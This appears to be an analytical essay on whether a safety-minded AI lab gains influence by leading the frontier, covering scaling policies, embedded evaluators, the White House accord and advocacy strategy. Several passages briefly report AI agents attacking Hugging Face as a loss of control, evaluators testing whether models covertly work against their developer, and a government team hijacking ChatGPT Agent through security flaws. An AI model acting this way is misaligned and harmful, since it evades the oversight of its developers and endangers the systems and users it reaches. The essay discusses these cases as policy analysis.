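Many people who know these risks still want the United States and its allies to develop AGI first. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The coalition would restrict its adversaries' access to chips, then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy.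 He hoped its adversaries would eventually find it better to join the coalition than to compete with it.

The argument is mainly that if democracies hold back and their rivals don't, an autocracy could gain a decisive advantage and use it to make its rule permanent and extend it abroad. Its own people could not vote it out, whereas citizens of a democracy have some chance of correcting a mistake through elections, courts and a free press. Supporters add that a comfortable lead gives time for safety work, and that a rival is more likely to sign a treaty when it is clearly losing. The United States and its allies also control most of the supply of advanced chips, so they could try to gain this lead by slowing others down rather than speeding up themselves.

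These are good reasons not to give a lead away but weaker reasons to race to superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman distinguish between the two. A country can stay ahead in AI generally, and keep its army up to date, without a crash programme to build the one system its rivals would most fear. Hoping that a losing rival will sign a treaty is also risky if the rival believes it is about to lose everything, because a desperate attack looks most attractive then.

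The argument that democracies should lead in AI gives little support to private control. If they should lead because they answer to their citizens, elected officials have a better claim than a chief executive to direct the work. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), thought it absurd to expect the American government to let a start-up build superintelligence. He predicted some kind of government project by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts with the labs.

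Amodei has tried to support democracies while limiting what they do with AI. He wrote in January 2026 that they should use it for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Anthropic tried to apply this rule when it refused to allow the two uses, and both refusals are reasonable. But a supplier can't enforce such limits for long when its customer can punish it and buy from others. Congress could forbid both uses by law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever lab it hired.

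## How much influence has a leading position bought, and can it be had another way?

Anthropic could not dictate how the Pentagon used AI. The usual argument for being at the frontier is that other labs and governments will follow a careful lab's example, which doesn't require that kind of control. Step six is the further claim that nobody could get comparable influence by a less risky route.

The best evidence of influence is a decision that somebody else made differently because of it. Access to powerful people is much weaker evidence. Obsolete notes that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis sat at the same table as the G7 leaders in June 2026. That shows how much status the labs have gained, but not whether any government acted differently as a result.

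### How one careful lab could improve the others

Amodei expects his "Race to the Top" to spread good practice partly through hiring and published safety methods. He also thinks that a lab's published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. His evidence about staff is his own experience of recruiting, and he refers to the practice that attracted them only as "X", so the claim is hard to check. thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate the practice's importance.

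The practices other labs copy from a lab could easily matter more than anything it does with its own models. Suppose five labs each contribute 4 percentage points to a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a new practice cuts a lab's contribution by a quarter. If one lab adopts it, the total falls by 1 point. If the other four also adopt it but each get only half the benefit, the total falls by 3 points. But if they would have adopted it a year later anyway, the first lab deserves credit only for their reduction in risk during that year.

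### Who copied scaling policies

A scaling policy specifies which dangerous abilities a lab will test its models for, and what safeguards it needs before it continues training or releases a model with those abilities. Anthropic was the first lab to publish one, and its main American rivals followed within a year and a half.

| Company | Policy | First published | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Britain was preparing an AI summit at Bletchley Park |
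| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | The summit had taken place the month before |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | A second summit opened in Seoul four days later |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | The deadline agreed in Seoul |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | February 2025 | The same deadline |

The order fits Amodei's account, but the dates suggest that much of the influence came from governments. Before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI announced the team that would write its framework a few days before the summit opened. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such policies by the following February. Competition for staff may have influenced OpenAI and Google, but Meta and xAI seem more likely to have been responding to the deadline,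 and xAI took another six months to finish its draft.

Anthropic didn't invent the idea either. When it published its policy, it credited ARC Evals, the small nonprofit now called METR, with the framework that inspired it. Anthropic's contribution was to show that a company with investors and customers could adopt such a policy, which probably made it harder for other labs to call the idea impractical.

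OpenAI's version was a fairly close copy. The company rated models from low to critical in four areas of risk. It promised not to release a model that still scored high after safeguards, and not to keep developing one that still scored critical. Google called its first version exploratory and planned to put it into practice by early 2025.

The labs also copied one another's exceptions, so imitation can evidently weaken standards as well as raise them. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and OpenAI reserved a similar right in April 2025. Anthropic dropped its policy's best-known feature, the promise to pause, in February 2026.

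Two companies can act alike without one imitating the other. Two months after Anthropic put its stricter protections against biological weapons on Claude Opus 4, OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic, or the two companies' models may have reached the same level of ability at about the same time.

Scaling policies are still the best example of a race to the top, and Anthropic started that race when it was not in the lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model at the time and remained so for another five months. So the example supports having a credible lab near the frontier, but gives little reason to be first.

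### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

By September 2026 Anthropic was one of the leaders, and Amodei asked the industry for a much larger change. In an essay, he proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would have embedded evaluators with access like that of employees, whom he compared to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

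Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Musk named no policy.

Outsiders had proposed something similar years earlier. *Coordinated Pausing*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published in 2023, suggested that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause certain work when a model fails. Other developers would then pause related work, and all would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The paper gives four versions: developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, developers agree to pause together, a single auditor tests everyone's models, or the law requires both the tests and the pauses. No group of frontier labs adopted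 such a scheme.

Amodei got a promise from his main rival within hours. His position surely helped, because Altman could not dismiss him as someone who did not understand the business. But circumstances had also changed. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written the previous weekend that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Altman may have been ready to agree with anyone respectable who said so first.

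### What happened to the promise of evaluators

Anthropic's own talks with evaluators were difficult. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express, says that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. By 8 October it had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators, but nobody has publicly explained why.

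On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to its internal systems, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. Other evaluators had less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out the terms of the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, would look for signs that OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. METR would examine misbehaviour in one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce would spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire would analyse the inner workings of models,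 mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The table compares the fullest arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, without internal Slack messages |
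| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public | OpenAI may redact confidential material but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |

Apollo's team also can't speak freely with everyone at OpenAI. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts them, they must tell the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). To publish something an employee told them, they need either OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they may disclose the refusal. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that this kind of work has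 no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The published terms support Korbak, though he may resent his dismissal. In Amodei's plan, the evaluators' main job was to check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four projects does this, but he welcomes them because they could reveal problems that OpenAI's own tests missed.

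So OpenAI copied the promise within hours but took two months to copy even part of the practice. The same is likely to happen with other burdensome practices, because a rival gets most of the good publicity from making the promise, before it takes on most of the burden of keeping it.

### Washington's answer

The call to slow down made less progress with the American government. Four days before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said "We can't pause", arguing that China would not and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. Later that month President Trump said the United States would not put on the brakes. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026).

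On the same day, he and executives from six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains the four layers of oversight that companies agreed to:

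- Technical controls, including monitoring of models during training and measures to stop them hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Each company can choose its own auditor, and the accord sets no common method of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually make the accord more useful.

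The parts of Amodei's plan that require least of companies and governments have been adopted most widely. The accord endorses something close to his first step but doesn't limit speed. On the third step, he credits the White House with setting up an incident hotline with China and encouraging further cooperation. A hotline could help in a crisis, but it doesn't slow anyone down. Apart from Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run, the essay has had little visible effect on the pace of development.

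It is also hard to tell how much of OpenAI's November programme was due to Amodei, because OpenAI had several reasons to invite outsiders in. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its agreements to the accord, and thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise. California sued OpenAI that week, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

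Amodei has since asked for more, outlining in November a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace frontier development. If Congress passes anything like it, the case that a leading position brings influence will become much stronger.

### A board seat for $30 million

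In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI safety, announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. The foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it a chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. The grant and board seat looked like a way to influence a frontier lab without starting one.

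The blogger Ben Hoffman criticised the deal the following month in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. Some people had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's donors had pledged. Hoffman thought the low price was a warning sign. If OpenAI did not much need the money, it was probably getting something else, and he thought this was the approval of the best-known funder concerned about AI risk. The foundation would be telling the people who trusted it that OpenAI was a good safety project. In another essay that spring, he argued that OpenAI was making humanity less safe.

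His argument about the price isn't conclusive. OpenAI had received only part of the $1 billion its donors had pledged, and by that autumn its founders were struggling to see how to raise enough. But he was right that approval can be worth more than money to a new lab, because it helps with recruitment. Anyone who buys a seat like this has to count that help, as well as the money, as something they are giving the lab.

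While Karnofsky served on the board, until 2021, OpenAI wrote its charter, created its profit cap and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, more than 30 times the size of the grant. He may have influenced any of these decisions in private, but it is hard to name one that he changed. He also had a close personal tie to OpenAI's staff, which Open Philanthropy disclosed when it made the grant. He was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked there. He left the board after she and Dario co-founded Anthropic.

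That September Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board. Two years later she was in the majority that dismissed Altman and then had to take him back, so even several seats might not have given the foundation much control.

### Evaluators, states and employees

METR is a good test of what outsiders can do, because it has expertise but no frontier model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the group's first evaluations for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. When METR tested GPT-4, it warned that it could not judge the risk reliably without the final version and a chance to fine-tune the model.

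METR's influence has grown since then. Besides originating the idea of scaling policies, it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Amodei linked to that investigation when he gave the attack as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down, so METR probably helped change the mind of a frontier lab's head. In August 2026 METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which is less than a thousandth of what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. METR's main problem is that it can examine only what a lab agrees to show it, and more money would not solve that.

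Government testers have changed some products. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The testers at first thought OpenAI's existing protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but when they combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI itself, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated its user on other websites. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that its work with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, including joint tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, led to stronger protections. OpenAI has an interest in looking cooperative, but it is unlikely to have invented a serious flaw in its own product. These changes are useful, but they were made to a product already on sale, and persuading a lab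 not to build or release a model would be much harder.

States can do more, because they do not need a lab's permission. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A company can still rewrite an inconvenient scaling policy, but it can no longer just abandon it. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the law and kept a different one as its actual policy. Since a lab that cares about safety did this, less careful ones may well do the minimum.

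The clearest case of outsiders changing a major decision is OpenAI's restructuring. In April 2025 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, former OpenAI employees and others published a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control. OpenAI dropped that part of its plan the following month. The campaigners owned no shares and had no model, but they took a good argument to officials with the legal power to act on it. The officials were already looking into the matter, so the letter may have only strengthened their position.

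Employees have a different kind of influence, since a lab needs them. Amodei's essay followed a July 2026 letter from lab employees and came four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. But Amodei mentioned neither protest among his reasons for changing his mind, and they may only have made the essay easier to publish. Employees who speak up can also lose their jobs. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration, and other staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers who wrote about Coxon's departure in *The Indian Express*, argue that the public should not have to depend on employees to learn that something is going wrong.

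### Why seeking power provokes resistance

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that people concerned about AI safety were paying too little attention to how their strategies looked to outsiders. He called the movement "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to increase its own power, whatever its motives. His examples included raising large sums, placing people in governments and companies, keeping research secret and trying to shape the values of AI systems.

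He thought three things led the movement to seek power more than most advocacy groups do. Its members tend to judge actions by their results, so gaining power looks like an obvious first step. They feel they have little time and that nobody else will act. They have concentrated on a small elite with similar motives, while other movements try to win over the public.

He added that society strongly resists anyone who seems to be gathering power, whatever their reasons. People had already attacked the movement for keeping models private and relying on billionaires, and a rival movement had formed around faster development and open models. This suspicion is sensible, because people who want power often invent good reasons for it afterwards. He also expected that as more people realised what AI is worth, those who are best at winning power would join the struggle, and idealists who planned to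 take control would face much tougher opponents.

Ngo recommended working on legitimacy and competence instead. Work that informs the public or prevents any group from gaining too much power is less likely to provoke resistance. And as AI improves, more people will take it seriously, so it will matter less whether those in charge were already worried about it and more whether they can handle a crisis. He also warned against feeling responsible for making everything turn out well. Someone who feels this way will see other people's freedom to disagree as a threat to the plan. They will try to control those people, provoke more resistance, and conclude that they need still more control.

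Several readers replied that OpenAI was seeking far more power than its critics were, and that he should have mentioned his employer. He added a disclaimer and said he had focused on the safety movement because people already expect companies to seek power. One reader worried that his advice could lead people to support only policies that large AI companies find comfortable.

Others questioned the comparison with other movements, arguing that environmentalists also felt that time was short, recruited among elites and wanted to reorganise much of the economy. Ngo answered that he had said "most" advocacy groups, not all, and that movements differ in too many ways to rank precisely. Readers also disagreed about what environmentalism teaches. Some thought a backlash was inevitable, because any rule against pollution imposes costs on somebody. In that case, campaigners who tried to avoid all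 resistance would achieve nothing. Others thought the movement's most uncompromising members had made the backlash worse by demanding expensive measures with small benefits.

Another reply was that asking a government to act is very different from acting oneself. A campaigner who persuades Congress to restrict AI gains almost no personal power, even if the policy gives the state a great deal. This is a fair correction to Ngo's use of the term. It also strengthens his advice, since it suggests that founders who want a dangerous technology controlled should prefer routes that leave control with somebody else.

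The record since 2024 fits his argument reasonably well. Amodei says critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture the regulators because it called for regulation, and the company's opponents in the Pentagon dispute used its own warnings against it. The attorneys general faced less of this suspicion when they intervened at OpenAI, because the law had given them the job. But an organization can be legitimate and still have little influence. A lab can deny METR access, for example, even if everyone trusts METR's motives.

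### Does a careful lab end up opposing a slowdown?

Some critics think a careful lab weakens support for strict regulation, which they consider worse than provoking resistance. They argue that the lab softens its message because it needs investors and talented staff, who won't readily back or join a company whose leaders say that everyone should slow down until the technology is provably safe. Politicians then hear from the industry's most trusted safety experts that moderate rules are enough, which makes campaigners for stronger rules look extreme.

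Anthropic's early record gives this objection some support. In July 2024 it asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, by removing much of the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had occurred. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic mostly asked for transparency in those years. He says the risks were real but nobody knew what form they would take, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the main dangers. The argument is reasonable, but a company trying to catch up would also have had an interest in believing it.

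Anthropic's later record counts against the objection, since an ordinary company would be unlikely to ask for so much regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. By mid-2026 it wanted a system like the one for aircraft, in which qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would prevent states from going further, and says that obeying safety laws should not protect companies from being sued.

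He still calls stopping AI development undesirable. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. A clear answer would help outsiders separate his doubts about China from his hopes for the technology and his company.

The objection applies better to the industry as a whole. OpenAI's leaders called for restraint in September, but Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Politicians should judge what a lab supports by looking at which bills its lobbyists oppose.

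### What the frontier adds to expertise

Many of these ideas came from people without a frontier model. METR originated scaling policies, and researchers at a think tank worked out a scheme for coordinated pauses three years before Amodei's essay. Labs also have less exclusive knowledge of how models behave than they did in 2023, because outsiders can download and study powerful models. Outsiders can't study the newest systems or a lab's internal training methods this way.

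A frontier lab can also set an example at its own expense. Executives may doubt a think tank that says companies can afford safeguards, but they find it harder to argue with a competitor that uses them and still makes money. The lab can offer good researchers another place to work, which gives rivals a reason to copy whatever attracts those researchers. METR has neither advantage and could not gain either through expertise.

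The lab also decides who gets to see its models. METR's staff brought the same expertise to Anthropic and OpenAI, but they could learn much more at Anthropic because its leaders let them. This gives the lab influence over safety, but mostly because no law requires it to give evaluators access. If Congress gave evaluators a right of entry, as bank supervisors have, they could enter labs whether or not the founders were sympathetic.

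Whether this extra influence justifies starting a lab depends on what the same people could have done elsewhere. In the original break-even example, a lab with a net benefit of half a point did worse than outside work that lowered the risk by 1 point. The founder of such a lab could be right that it had more influence and made the world safer, and still have chosen the worse option.
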